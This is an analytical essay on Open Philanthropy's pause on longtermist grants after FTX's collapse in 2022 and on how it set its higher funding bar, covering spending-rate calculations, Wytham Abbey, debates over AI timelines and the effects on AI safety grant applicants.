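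Dickens's two critics, Jakob and a commenter named Denkenberger, raised subtler points about the future. Jakob argued that if a funder can predict that its bar will fall, it should lower the bar today. Suppose this year's bar is 6 and the funder expects next year's to be 4. It could move $10 million from a project worth 4 next year to a project worth 5 that it is about to reject. It should keep doing this until the two bars are equal. Jakob noted that an unexpected loss of funding still raises the bar under this rule, because the funder couldn't plan for it.

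The rule also needs an adjustment for investment returns. In Berger and Favaloro's example, a 7% annual return turns $1 million in 2022 into about $2 million by 2032. A funder with that return should accept half as much good per dollar from a grant in 2032 as from one in 2022, so it should lower today's bar only if it expects the good done per dollar to fall faster than that. Open Philanthropy did not expect such a fall. Karnofsky's working assumption was that good opportunities would grow faster than capital over the next few years, which would push the bar up. By Jakob's own reasoning, that was an argument for raising the bar early.

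Denkenberger argued that effective altruism might keep producing billionaires, which could justify even 2022's rate of spending without FTX. This is mostly an argument that the bar was too high before the collapse. There was little reason to think the chance of new billionaires had improved between October and November 2022, and FTX's expected billions had gone. Open Philanthropy had also just relied on a forecast of this kind and been badly wrong. It still allowed for new funders in its global health simulation, and Karnofsky hoped that others would join the longtermist field within about 20 years. Sixteen months after the collapse, Berger still saw little other philanthropic money going to catastrophic risks from AI, despite the surge of public interest.

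Berger also supported a higher bar because he wanted to avoid "the rashness and profligacy" of some grants from what he called the FTX era. If a new donor as large as the Future Fund appeared, a shortage of money would no longer be a reason for the higher bar, but someone who thought plentiful money had made grantmakers careless would still want to keep at least part of the increase.

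## What did Open Philanthropy pause, and for how long?

On 10 November 2022, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy was pausing most new funding commitments in its three longtermist programmes: AI risk, biosecurity, and the growth of the effective altruism community. He hoped to end the pause "within a month or so". It lasted about seven weeks, and Open Philanthropy did not announce its end until 30 January 2023.

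The announcement came the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In it, Karnofsky said the FTX foundation's money might be lost, and he did not yet know how far the bar would rise.

### Why stop before knowing the new bar?

Open Philanthropy's grantmakers were working from guidance that its leadership already thought was too generous. Any grant they approved under that guidance might use up money that a better project would need a few months later. A funder can't easily take a grant back, and many grants run for more than a year, but most applicants can survive a month's delay.

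Suppose a funder's bar has been 3, and it knows only that the new bar will be between 4 and 8. It can safely approve a proposal worth 9 and reject one worth 3, but it can't yet judge one worth 6. If it approves that proposal and the bar turns out to be 8, it has funded a project it should have turned down. If it sets the bar first, it avoids this mistake, provided the project can wait that long.

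The pause was stricter than this reasoning requires. Karnofsky said the exceptions would mostly be grants that were time-sensitive and also seemed highly likely to clear the new bar, so an excellent proposal with no deadline would usually have had to wait. He didn't explain why, but staff time is a likely reason, since the heads of the grantmaking teams were also ranking their past grants to work out where the new bar should be.

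### What carried on

Open Philanthropy promised to honour its existing commitments and to give core grantees any money they needed to avoid damaging disruption to their work. Karnofsky did not say which grantees counted as core. He expected relatively small grants to qualify as exceptions more often than large ones, which makes sense for a funder unsure of its bar because a mistaken small grant wastes less money.

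The open calls for applications stayed open by default, but staff delayed evaluating most new applications, so most people who applied in late November had to wait for a review.

The pause did not apply to global health and wellbeing, because FTX's foundation had concentrated on longtermist work. Good Ventures lists December 2022 grants of $4.2 million to GiveWell and $3.4 million to Malaria No More, which campaigns for malaria funding. It also lists $6.3 million that month for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions. That grant is filed under forecasting, which was not one of the three paused programmes. However, Open Philanthropy later put forecasting in the same portfolio as AI and biosecurity.

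Open Philanthropy made a further exception by opening an emergency call for applications from people in its longtermist areas who had lost funding from the FTX Future Fund. They could apply if the fund had never paid them everything it promised, or if they had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors and depositors. People whose funding was affected in some other way could also apply, such as those expecting money from one of the fund's grantees.

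Staff warned that a sizeable fraction of applicants might not clear the higher bar, but said they would give some weight to stability and continuity. They aimed to answer by the applicant's deadline, or within six weeks if the request wasn't urgent. Borderline cases could take longer because Open Philanthropy was still deciding how high to set the bar.

One reader suggested that Open Philanthropy could help more cheaply by promising to cover grantees if FTX's creditors later forced them to return money, rather than replacing the money at once. Staff replied that they did not expect to offer this. Another reader pointed out that such a promise might make lawsuits more likely, since creditors would have more reason to sue a grantee with a rich backer.

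Bastian Stern of Open Philanthropy offered other large donors a choice between contributing to the emergency effort and receiving particular kinds of applications, with the applicants' permission. He noted that a contribution would in effect replace some of Open Philanthropy's own spending. A donor who wanted to increase the total was therefore probably better off asking for applications and funding some that Open Philanthropy would turn down. Five months after the call opened, a reader asked under the announcement whether it had led to any grants, and how many, but got no reply there.

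### How long did it last, and what could applicants know?

Karnofsky announced the end of the pause on 30 January in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. He wrote that the pause had stopped applying about a month earlier, once staff had enough internal guidance to work with. Writing about it publicly had taken the extra time. The pause therefore ended around the turn of the year, about three weeks later than he had first hoped.

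For most of January, grantmakers were using a new bar while the latest public statement was still that most new commitments were on hold. Anyone relying on that statement would have thought the pause lasted 81 days, when it lasted about 50. The difference mattered most to people who had not yet applied, who could have lost a month by waiting for the pause to end even though calls for proposals stayed open throughout.

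Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy still expected to spend billions of dollars on its longtermist areas over the coming decades, and that many of the people it asked to wait were likely to get funding within three months, or by about 10 February. But applicants could not tell whether they would be among them, because he gave no examples of projects that would clearly pass or fail.

Applicants who had heard nothing by mid-December would also have had trouble telling whether a grantmaker had read their proposal and had doubts, or hadn't opened it yet. The difference would matter to someone deciding whether to accept another job. Grant investigators may have told some applicants more in private, since Karnofsky expected to ask many applicants directly to wait.

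The exception for urgent requests also favoured people who were about to run out of money. A researcher with two weeks of funding left had a case for an immediate decision, but an equally good researcher with six months of savings probably did not. This was a reasonable way to prevent harm during a short pause, but it meant that how soon people got answers depended on their finances as well as the quality of their work.

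### AI grants dated during the pause

Open Philanthropy's grants database contains plenty of AI grants from these months. The published entries for its AI programme come to about $10.9 million for November 2022 and $1.3 million for December, and at least one more is dated January 2023. These are ten of them:

| Recipient | Purpose | Listed date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | General support | November 2022 | $5,160,000 |
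| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers | November 2022 | $2,047,268 |
| AI Safety Support | MATS | November 2022 | $1,538,000 |
| Alignment Research Center | General support | November 2022 | $1,250,000 |
| Northeastern University | Research on the inner workings of language models | November 2022 | $562,128 |
| FAR AI | General support | December 2022 | $625,000 |
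| Georgetown University | Policy fellowship | December 2022 | $239,061 |
| FAR AI | Research on the inner workings of AI models | December 2022 | $50,000 |
| FAR AI | Prize for finding tasks that larger models do worse | December 2022 | $49,500 |
| University of California, Santa Cruz | Making AI systems harder to fool | January 2023 | $114,000 |

November was the AI programme's fourth-largest month of 2022 by grant value, behind March, April and August. This is consistent with Open Philanthropy's pause, because staff may have decided on the grants listed that month before the pause began.

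According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an Open Philanthropy investigator typically spends one to three months looking into a proposal, and then senior staff decide whether to recommend it. An outside funder, such as Good Ventures, carries out legal checks and formally approves the grant before anyone gets paid. Open Philanthropy wrote in an older description that this last stage usually took around a month, and occasionally three to six months or more.

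Coefficient Giving also reports that the median wait between the staff's decision and payment in 2024 was 22 days for American nonprofits outside universities and 50 days for American universities. The waits in 2022 may have been different, but these figures give a rough idea of how far a grant's date could lag behind the decision.

If the listed dates are close to the payment dates, a November grant to an American nonprofit with a typical wait for payment would have been decided by 8 November, two days before Karnofsky's announcement. A grant to a university could have been decided on 9 November and listed under a date in late December. If the dates instead mark the staff's decision, some of the November grants could still have been decided in the first nine days of the month. Either way, the investigations behind most of these grants probably began well before the pause, so the November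 entries are weak evidence that staff were making exceptions.

For example, the Alignment Research Center, which works on methods for making AI systems act in line with human interests, received $1.25 million over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. It had received $265,000 that March. Open Philanthropy is unlikely to have rushed into a two-year commitment nearly five times as large while it was unsure of its bar. Staff may have already decided where to set the bar, or they may have thought the centre would clear any bar they might choose, but the listing doesn't show which.

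The two MATS entries also continued earlier support, since both paid for the programme's third cohort and Open Philanthropy had funded the previous one in April. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* lists three grants under a single date, so the staff may not have made all three decisions at the same time.

FAR AI, an American nonprofit that does alignment research, is a better candidate for a real exception. If the December dates on its three grants mark payments, the median wait of 22 days would put the decisions between 9 November and 9 December. If they mark decisions, staff decided in December. Either way, the estimated decision dates fall almost entirely within the pause. Two of the grants were for about $50,000, small enough to fit what Karnofsky had said about exceptions. But half of all grants take longer than the median, so an earlier decision is quite possible.

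The community programme's December entries include a much larger grant of $11.4 million in general support for the Effective Ventures Foundation. That charity then legally housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, two of the movement's main organisations. This looks like money to keep a core grantee running, though it could also be a renewal staff had approved before the pause.

The January grant supported two graduate students and followed a grant two years earlier, according to Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)*. The pause had ended by January, so staff may have approved the grant under the new guidance. They may instead have approved it in November or December, since universities often wait a long time for payment.

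The drop from $10.9 million in November to $1.3 million in December isn't a good measure of the pause either, because one or two large grants can account for most of a month's total. The AI grants dated September and October 2022 came to only about $0.7 million together, before Open Philanthropy had paused anything.

Open Philanthropy publishes almost all its grants in its database, but it withholds some for reasons of safety, privacy or impact, and it publishes others late. A bigger limitation is that the database contains only grants that Open Philanthropy made. It doesn't record the applications that staff set aside in November and December, or how many of those applicants gave up before anyone read their proposals.

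## How was the new bar set, and how high was it?

Open Philanthropy set the new bar by ranking longtermist grants it had already made and working out how far down the list it could afford to fund. About 55% of the money it had given over the previous 18 months would have cleared the new bar. Karnofsky described the method in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* and called it a "very messy, pragmatic exercise" meant to produce guidance quickly.

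### Ranking the old grants

The head of each grantmaking team ranked their team's grants, using rough estimates of impact and grantmakers' intuitions. Karnofsky then merged the rankings, mostly deferring to the team heads but adding some of his own judgement. The combined list covered nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the period, plus some grants by funders associated with FTX.

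The merging of the teams' lists is the least explained step. Each team's ranking covered only one field, so it could show that one AI lab was a better use of money than another, but not how either compared with a project to detect pandemics. Merging the lists required those comparisons, and Karnofsky did not say how he made them.

Karnofsky asked the rankers, in effect, which of any two grants they would make if they could make only one. When the grants differ in size, this can give a different order from ranking by good done per dollar. Suppose a $5 million grant does 9 units of good per dollar and a $50,000 grant does 10. A funder that picks the small one has $4.95 million left over. The small grant is the right choice if the funder can spend that money elsewhere at 9.5 units per dollar, but not if it can get only 5. The rankers would therefore have needed a rough idea of the bar to produce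 the list that was meant to be used to find it. After talking with his colleague Bastian Stern, Karnofsky decided that impact per dollar was the better standard. He suspected most of the rankers had used it anyway, since his instructions were vague.

In some cases the rankers split a grant into tranches and ranked each one separately. The first $1 million for a project might rank far above the next $1 million, because projects usually fund their most useful work first. A higher bar could therefore reduce a grant without ending it.

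Karnofsky and his colleagues divided the finished list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1. They worked out what it would have cost to fund everything at tier 2 and better, then at tier 3 and better, and so on. With "a heavy dose of intuition", they decided to fund everything at tier 4 and better. They would also fund tier 5 grants that were quick to investigate, but grantmakers had to avoid any suggestion of long-term support, because Open Philanthropy might later stop funding that tier.

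Grant investigators were to fund whatever they thought was at least as good value as the weakest tier 4 grants, rather than apply a numerical cutoff. Karnofsky assumed they knew some of those grants well enough to make the comparison.

### How much could Open Philanthropy afford?

Turning a ranking into a bar requires a budget, so Karnofsky's team estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if it wanted to use up its longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years.

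The calculation is the one a bank uses for a loan with equal payments. Let *K* be the starting capital, *r* the yearly return after inflation, and *s* the share of the starting capital that the funder spends at the end of each year. After *n* years it has

*K*(1 + *r*)^*n* − *sK*[(1 + *r*)^*n* − 1]/*r*

The first term is what the capital would have grown to if the funder had spent nothing. The second is everything it spent, plus the returns that money would have earned. Setting the total to zero and solving for *s* gives

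*s* = *r*/(1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

Karnofsky assumed a return of 5% and gave the figures for 20 and 50 years. The formula also gives the rates for shorter periods:

| Years until the money runs out | Share of starting capital spent each year |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23.1% |
| 10 | 13.0% |
| 20 | 8.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% |
| Never | 5.0% |

Spending the money over 20 years instead of 50 raises yearly spending by less than half, because spending over 50 years comes mostly from investment returns. Karnofsky therefore thought the choice between the two made little difference. The length of the period matters much more below 20 years, where the funder has to spend its capital quickly.

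His team also assumed that 30% to 50% of Open Philanthropy's capital would count as longtermist. The historical share was about 30%, and Karnofsky called the assumption conservative because an internal review might eventually push the share above 50%. Multiplying the two ranges gives a yearly longtermist budget of 1.6% to 4% of all Open Philanthropy's capital. Going from 30% to 50% raises the budget by two thirds, so this assumption affected the budget more than the number of years did.

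Karnofsky wrote that spending under the new policy could "roughly double" before it would be on pace to exhaust the capital in about 20 years. That pace is about 8% a year, so Open Philanthropy would start by spending about 4% of its longtermist capital a year. At the assumed return of 5%, the capital would at first grow.

He left this room because he expected the number of good projects to grow faster than capital for a few years. The room was smaller than it sounds, because at the 50% yearly growth in fundable projects that Berger later estimated, spending at a fixed bar would double in about 21 months.

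The 4% figure also allows a rough check on the exercise. Haydn Belfield's count of published grants is about $157 million a year. If that was the spending Karnofsky had in mind, the 4% figure implies longtermist capital of about $3.9 billion and total capital of between $7.8 billion and $13 billion. Cook and Corlouer put Open Philanthropy's capital in 2021 at about $17.8 billion. Halving that to account for the losses of 2022 gives $8.9 billion, which is within the range.

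### What does 55% measure?

About 40% of the dollars Open Philanthropy had granted over the 18 months would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70% for tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's estimate of 55% is halfway between these figures, which is what you would get if half the tier 5 money met the conditions. He left the FTX-linked grants out of these percentages. He added that the other 45% of past grants weren't necessarily bad.

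Belfield tried to reconstruct the list and counted $235 million across 142 published grants. Of that total, about $94 million would have cleared tier 4, $165 million tier 5, and $129 million would have cleared the bar on Karnofsky's central estimate.

The grants ranged from $2,400 to $38.9 million, with the largest going to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. The ten largest added up to $129 million, which happens to be 55% of the total. If only those ten had cleared the new bar, 55% of the dollars would have passed but only 7% of the grants. If only the seven largest had failed, 54% of the dollars and 95% of the grants would have passed.

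Neither extreme is likely, but Karnofsky's percentage is consistent with both. A student who wanted $20,000 couldn't tell from it whether small requests had become much harder to get approved or barely harder. Another commenter, Rubi Hudson, asked for separate figures for individuals and organisations. Karnofsky answered several other questions under the post that March but didn't answer Hudson's.

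The percentage also leaves out the applicants Open Philanthropy was already turning down, so it isn't the success rate for all applicants. Suppose 100 people each ask for $100,000 and 40 of them clear the old bar. If 55% of those 40 also clear the new bar, 22 people get money, and the success rate drops from 40% to 22%. In practice, the pool of applicants was changing too, as people who had relied on the Future Fund began to apply.

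Belfield suggested a plainer reading, that a new project now had to be better than the average longtermist grant of the past 18 months, and asked whether this was "a wild misrepresentation". It is close if "average" means the median dollar, since a bar that 55% of the money clears is slightly below the median. But if a few past grants were far better than the rest, as grantmakers in this field often believe, the mean would be well above the median, and a proposal could be worse than the mean grant and still get funded.

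### Why spending could hold steady

Karnofsky expected longtermist spending to stay flat or rise in the coming years, despite the higher bar. Future spending depends on how many new proposals clear the bar, and the 55% figure is only for a set of past grants, had the bar applied to them.

On Belfield's figures, applying the new bar to the old mix of grants would have cut spending from about $157 million a year to $86 million. To keep spending level, Open Philanthropy needed another $71 million a year of projects above the bar. Projects worth less than half of what the Future Fund awarded in its first half-year would have filled that gap for a year. Growth in the field could also have filled it. If good projects increased by 50% a year, spending would have returned to $157 million in about 18 months, even without grants to former FTX grantees.

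Flat spending and a higher bar meant that applicants faced more competition for the same money. Much of what Open Philanthropy would once have given to its weaker grantees would now go to people it had not funded before.

### Wytham Abbey

Open Philanthropy did not publish the tiers, but its staff later said that the funding for Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford, would not have met the new bar. Good Ventures lists two grants to the Effective Ventures Foundation, together worth £17.3 million (about $23.2 million), to buy, renovate and run the house. If the venue turned out to be less cost-effective than the alternatives, the foundation would sell it and use the proceeds for its own running costs.

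The charity bought the house in April 2022, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). That falls within Karnofsky's 18 months, but the Wytham grant is missing from Belfield's list of the ten largest, probably because Open Philanthropy had not yet published it. At its full value, it would have been the second largest grant and about a fifth of all the dollars below the new bar, so a single grant can greatly change a percentage measured in dollars.

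In spring 2024 the charity said it would close the venue and sell the house. Several commenters on the *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* thought the real reason was bad publicity, since critics had mocked the house as a castle for effective altruists. One of them argued that closing it before finding a buyer made no economic sense, and that giving in would encourage online attacks on other projects.

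Max Daniel, who had led Open Philanthropy's evaluation, replied that he based his recommendation mainly on cost-effectiveness. He looked at how much money the house saved on events that would otherwise have rented a venue, how many events happened only because it was available, and whether the setting led to better conversations. Even without counting the capital tied up in the building, past running costs clearly exceeded what Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for these benefits under the new bar. Under the old bar, he wrote, the benefits would have "comfortably" exceeded the costs.

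Whether the venue might improve enough to clear the bar was a closer call. Publicity mattered a little here, mainly because some organisations might avoid the house. Daniel ranked it among his ten most important considerations but not the top three, below the venue's track record and practical matters such as the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. He said that if the other numbers had looked better, he would have spent more time on the effects of publicity, which might then have tipped the decision.

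Daniel's comparison is the best public evidence that the bar rose a lot, because a small increase would not have taken the same project from comfortably above the bar to clearly below it. But it is only one case, and the size of the increase in good per dollar remains unknown.

Berger argues that when funding halves, a funder should expect some old grants to fall below the bar. This is a fair response to anyone who judges a 2021 decision by a 2023 budget, but it doesn't address mistakes that would have counted against the grant at any bar. One commenter who had thought the purchase was clearly a good idea admitted underestimating staff and maintenance costs, and said there had been somewhat fewer excellent events than they had hoped.

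The house also sold for less than expected. When Open Philanthropy made the grant, its staff estimated the true cost in the low millions of dollars, because the charity could later sell the house. The charity sold it in November 2025 for £5.95 million, about a third of what Open Philanthropy had paid in. Renovation and running costs account for part of the difference, but the charity also received less for the house than it had paid. A more accurate estimate would have made the grant look worse even when money seemed plentiful.

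### Was a budget the wrong way to set a bar?

Open Philanthropy picked a reasonable rate of spending and accepted the bar that resulted. Karnofsky thought this method was second best to comparing each grant's value per dollar with that of future grants.

A fixed annual budget can lead a funder to support weaker projects when the supply of good ones is uneven. Suppose a funder budgets $10 million a year but finds only $4 million of excellent projects this year, and expects many more next year. If it sticks to the budget, it will spend the other $6 million on mediocre projects, whereas comparing values across years would lead it to save the money. Open Philanthropy's method avoided the worst of this problem because it used the spending rate only to choose the reference grants. Investigators then compared proposals with those grants, and total spending could rise or fall.

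The method's larger weakness is that Open Philanthropy could not check whether its bar for AI work matched its bar for anything else. Its global health staff could test a proposal against a stated amount of good per dollar. With Karnofsky's ranking, staff could tell whether one AI grant was better than another, but not whether the last dollar spent on AI did more good than the last dollar spent on bednets. That comparison matters a great deal because Open Philanthropy has to divide one pool of money between the two.

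Karnofsky distrusted the formal estimates he had seen, and thought staff time was better spent on finding and evaluating grants. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) illustrates the difficulty. It uses an economic model to estimate how much society should pay to avoid a catastrophe caused by AI. Even with a risk of about 1%, near the bottom of the range among AI experts, the estimate is at least 10% of the world's consumption every year. This result supports spending much more on AI safety in general, but it doesn't help a grantmaker choose between two labs. Any foundation would run out of money long before reaching that limit, so it still has to rank its options.

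Estimates were easier to make for particular kinds of grant. Daniel could compare Wytham's running costs with what Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for extra events, because he was considering one venue and a few measurable benefits. More estimates like this might have let Open Philanthropy check parts of the ranking without first estimating the value of the long-run future.

### Should Open Philanthropy have published the tiers?

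Karnofsky wrote that he couldn't give much public detail about the bar because Open Philanthropy defined it by reference to specific grants. A commenter, weeatquince, asked him to publish the whole list. Drawing on experience with Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, weeatquince said the organisation's researchers found it much easier to judge what funders would support in global health than in biosecurity, and that uncertainty about future funding was putting off potential founders. The commenter argued that a public list would also help other donors find gaps and let outsiders challenge Open Philanthropy's judgement. Weeatquince had recently been able to criticise the Long-Term Future Fund for neglecting policy work only because that fund published its evaluations, and the criticism had led other funders to look into the area.

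Another commenter, Aleks_K, thought a public list would create first-class and second-class organisations, because readers would apply the tier to the whole organisation when Open Philanthropy had judged only one grant. Readers would also lack most of the information behind each placing, so they might draw the wrong lessons about the bar. Weeatquince replied that GiveWell managed to publish evaluations fairly often, and that Open Philanthropy could remove names and exact amounts.

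Jonas Vollmer suggested that grantees could volunteer to have their tiers published, and offered his own organisation, the Atlas Fellowship. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities and Oliver Habryka of Lightcone agreed to have their organisations' tiers published too. Belfield pointed out that Open Philanthropy would have to contact 100 to 120 grantees, many of whom would want to dispute their tier before publication. David Manheim thought half a dozen examples would provide at least 90% of the value, and the thread had already produced a third of them.

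Manheim's suggestion was the most practical. Open Philanthropy's own investigators understood the bar by knowing a few grants near it, and a handful of volunteers would have given outsiders something similar. Grantees with good tiers would normally be keener to volunteer, which would make the bar look higher than it was. But Vollmer and Wildeford had offered to publish even a poor result, and Wildeford believed that Open Philanthropy did not tell grantees their tiers. (Vollmer withdrew his proposal a few days later. He still wanted to know his organisation's tier, but he expected people to misread a public list.)

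Several commenters asked only that Open Philanthropy privately tell each grantee its own tier. Most of Aleks_K's objections don't apply to that, although some grantees would have asked for explanations, which take time to give. Another commenter, Jason, pointed out that staff had compiled the list quickly and had little reason to separate tier 1 carefully from tier 2, so he thought it safer to treat every placing as accurate only to within one tier. A grantee placed in tier 4 might then be anywhere from safely funded to funded only under conditions. Jason still thought grantees should be told, and he was right, because even a rough warning that a project was near the line would help its leaders decide whether to look for other donors.

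### Was 20 to 50 years too slow?

Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea asked why Karnofsky had chosen 20 and 50 years when many forecasters expected a much earlier arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. He wondered whether Open Philanthropy should consider spending at least its AI money within 5 to 10 years. By the formula above, that would mean spending 13% to 23% of the starting capital each year, compared with a planned initial rate of about 4%. Robi Rahman added that it made no sense to fund alignment research slowly over 50 years if AGI would arrive in 20.

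Tristan Cook agreed with Karnofsky's main reply, that Open Philanthropy should keep money for a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, although he and Guillaume Corlouer had argued that funders were spending too slowly. Their model allows for such a period. They call it a fire alarm, after which a funder knows when AGI will arrive and can spend much faster. Compared with having no alarm, a funder that could spend 10% of its money over the last six months did 36% better. One that could spend 20% over the last year did 56% better. (The measure is roughly the chance that AGI goes well, with successes further in the future counting for less.)

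Cook and Corlouer are inconsistent about whether funders should save more for the alarm. In their main results, the prospect of an alarm raises the best rate of spending beforehand, but in an appendix added a month later, Cook wrote that the best rate would probably be higher without one. They assume that before the alarm, doubling spending on research makes it grow 23% faster. Afterwards, doubling it achieves only about 4% more, because they expect panic, secrecy and a shortage of people who can still do useful work. If that is right, a funder should pay for most of its research well before crunch time. Karnofsky may have had a longer period in mind, perhaps several years, in which new projects could still get going.

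The gap between Open Philanthropy's plan and this model is also smaller than it first appears. Cook and Corlouer's headline range of 5% to 35% a year comes from single best guesses about each input. When Cook used a range of values for almost every input instead, the best constant rate was 4% to 6% of capital a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% after that. Open Philanthropy's starting rate of 4% was at the bottom of the first range, and doubling it would have brought it to 8%. (The percentages aren't quite comparable, because Cook's are shares of whatever capital remains each year and Karnofsky's are shares of the capital at the start.)

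Open Philanthropy's losses had also raised its spending rate. Cook and Corlouer estimated that it spent at most 2.6% of its AI money in 2021. After its assets halved, the same spending would have been about 5%.

None of these percentages deserves much confidence. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook admitted that he had spent as little as five minutes on some of them. In a second version, which covers people and skills as well as money, the community should work hardest *after* the most likely date for AGI, because its resources would still be growing quickly. A reader of Cook and Corlouer asked whether such a strange result was a reason to reject the model.

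*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* describes a slower schedule. The funder spends nothing on research while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, then about 3% of its capital a year once the median forecast for AGI is within a few decades. Much of the disagreement is about the value of leftover money. In that paper's model, money left after a safe transition to AGI can still do good, so early spending leaves less for later good, even if it helps with the transition. Cook and Corlouer count only the chance of success, so leftover money has no value in their model. Open Philanthropy has more reason than most AI funders to value leftover money because it also pays for malaria nets and vaccines.

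Uncertainty about when AI will arrive matters less than the argument between Cirstea and Karnofsky might suggest, at least for a funder that is already unsure. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared forecasts with median dates of 2027 and 2039. If a funder thought the two about equally likely, shifting its odds from 40% to 60% made almost no difference to the best plan. But a funder that went from near certainty about the later date to near certainty about the earlier one could do about 40% better by changing its plan. The gain from the opposite correction was about 20%. On these figures, wrongly planning for a late arrival is worse than wrongly planning for an early one, which supports Cirstea.

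Karnofsky's other argument for holding money back is that AI might arrive later than expected. This argument is weaker than it looks, because some projects that would help in that case have to start early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building up AI safety research in China, which would probably take a long time. A funder that expects to have 30 years may still want to start such projects now.

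The case for saving also depended on the return on the savings. Karnofsky assumed 5% a year after inflation, but Meta's share price more than tripled in the 14 months after his post. Any Meta stock that Moskovitz and Tuna still held would pay for far more research in 2024 than it could have in January 2023. Karnofsky could not have counted on that gain, but it means the delay did less harm than his critics had reason to fear.

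By 2026 the organisation was spending much faster. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, partly because transformative AI might be only a few years away. Karnofsky could point to this as the crunch-time spending he had wanted to save for. But the same post says that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. That was also true in January 2023, and it is the best argument that Open Philanthropy should have spent faster then.

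## What did the higher bar do to AI safety applicants?

Open Philanthropy's higher bar made money for AI safety work harder to get at a time when the Future Fund was gone and very few people at the remaining funders had time to read proposals. No public record shows how many refusals the bar alone caused. What applying was like is better documented, because the Long-Term Future Fund published its application numbers and Ajeya Cotra, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety research, described her workload in some detail.

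### More applicants, fewer funders

Nonlinear, a small group that funds work on AI risk, was one of the first to offer help. On 13 November 2022, three days after the Future Fund's team resigned, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022) offered bridge grants of under $10,000 to people who had been counting on the fund. Nonlinear had only a small budget, and after closing applications it referred people to Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other funders. In late 2022 Open Philanthropy, by far the largest of these, had paused most new commitments, although it had opened an emergency call for people who had lost FTX money.

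FTX's collapse also hurt researchers who had never dealt with it, because they now had to compete with its former grantees for grantmakers' time as well as for money. Suppose a grantmaker receives 20 proposals a month and can review 24. If she stops reviewing for two months, 40 pile up, and 20 more then arrive from people whose funder has failed. She can reduce this backlog of 60 by only 4 a month, so clearing it takes 15 months. If a colleague doubled the capacity to 48 a month, it would take just over two months. The pause and the extra applications would each have caused a modest delay at a well-staffed funder, but Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme was not well staffed.

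Five months after the collapse, Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that some researchers at top universities had not received money the Future Fund had promised them. Others were trying to repay their grants before anyone ordered them to, and a Cambridge student had dropped out. FTX's collapse would have caused these losses whatever bar Open Philanthropy chose, though Open Philanthropy might have made up for more of them with a lower bar.

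Open Philanthropy's existing grantees were at risk too. When a reader commenting on *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* asked whether many projects would lose their funding, Karnofsky said he expected more discontinuations than usual but gave no numbers. He said Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organisations time to plan around the change.

### The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar too

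For an individual researcher, the Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious alternative to Open Philanthropy. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, compared with about $257,000 there, and it accepted applications at any time for almost any project meant to improve the long-term future. It received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021. The average rose to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, according to the fund's payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

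At the end of 2022 the fund raised its own bar because less money was available for the whole field. Its managers give each application a numerical rating. Based on those ratings, the new bar would have ruled out 28% of their earlier grants from 2022, assuming the ratings were consistent over time.

On 3 July 2023, the fund had just under $1 million in reserve and was spending about $1 million a month. Bergal and colleagues temporarily put on hold the lowest-rated 40% or so of the grants that cleared the new bar. If that summer's applicants were about as good as those of early 2022, then out of every 100 grants the fund would once have made, 72 cleared the new bar and about 43 went ahead without delay.

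Applicants who did get money could not count on the old terms. Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightcone and helped manage the fund, had been setting researchers' stipends at about 30% below what industry would pay them. After the collapse he wondered whether the fund should cut stipends substantially to better withstand another shock, even if it lost talented people. He was undecided, and the fund still approved $220,000 for a year of Alexander Turner's alignment research. Linchuan Zhang, another manager, was still broadly glad that the fund had given $200,000 in early 2022 to the founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting website, but he thought the same sum was arguably much more costly a year later.

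The fund also became slower and less predictable. Its managers worked part-time, generally 3 to 10 hours a week. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal (2023) wrote that FTX's collapse brought more applications, made each decision harder and raised the stakes. It also kept at least one manager overwhelmingly busy with the aftermath. The median reply took 29 days, but the average was 54 because a few people waited much longer. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, commented that the lack of time had made the fund insular. Managers relied on people they knew to vouch for applicants, and new organisations were hard to assess because they took the longest to investigate.

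The fund supported 263 of 878 applications (30%) between March 2022 and March 2023, compared with 34 of 211 (16%) in 2020. Most of the later period came before the new bar, so the 30% is a poor guide to an applicant's chances in the spring of 2023. But it does suggest that the bar rose from an unusually low level, so getting money from the fund was not necessarily harder than it had ever been.

### Why Open Philanthropy offered to match donations

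The two funders' troubles were connected. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, according to Bergal and colleagues. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, 2023) gives the share as 40%. Bergal chaired the fund while working at Open Philanthropy.

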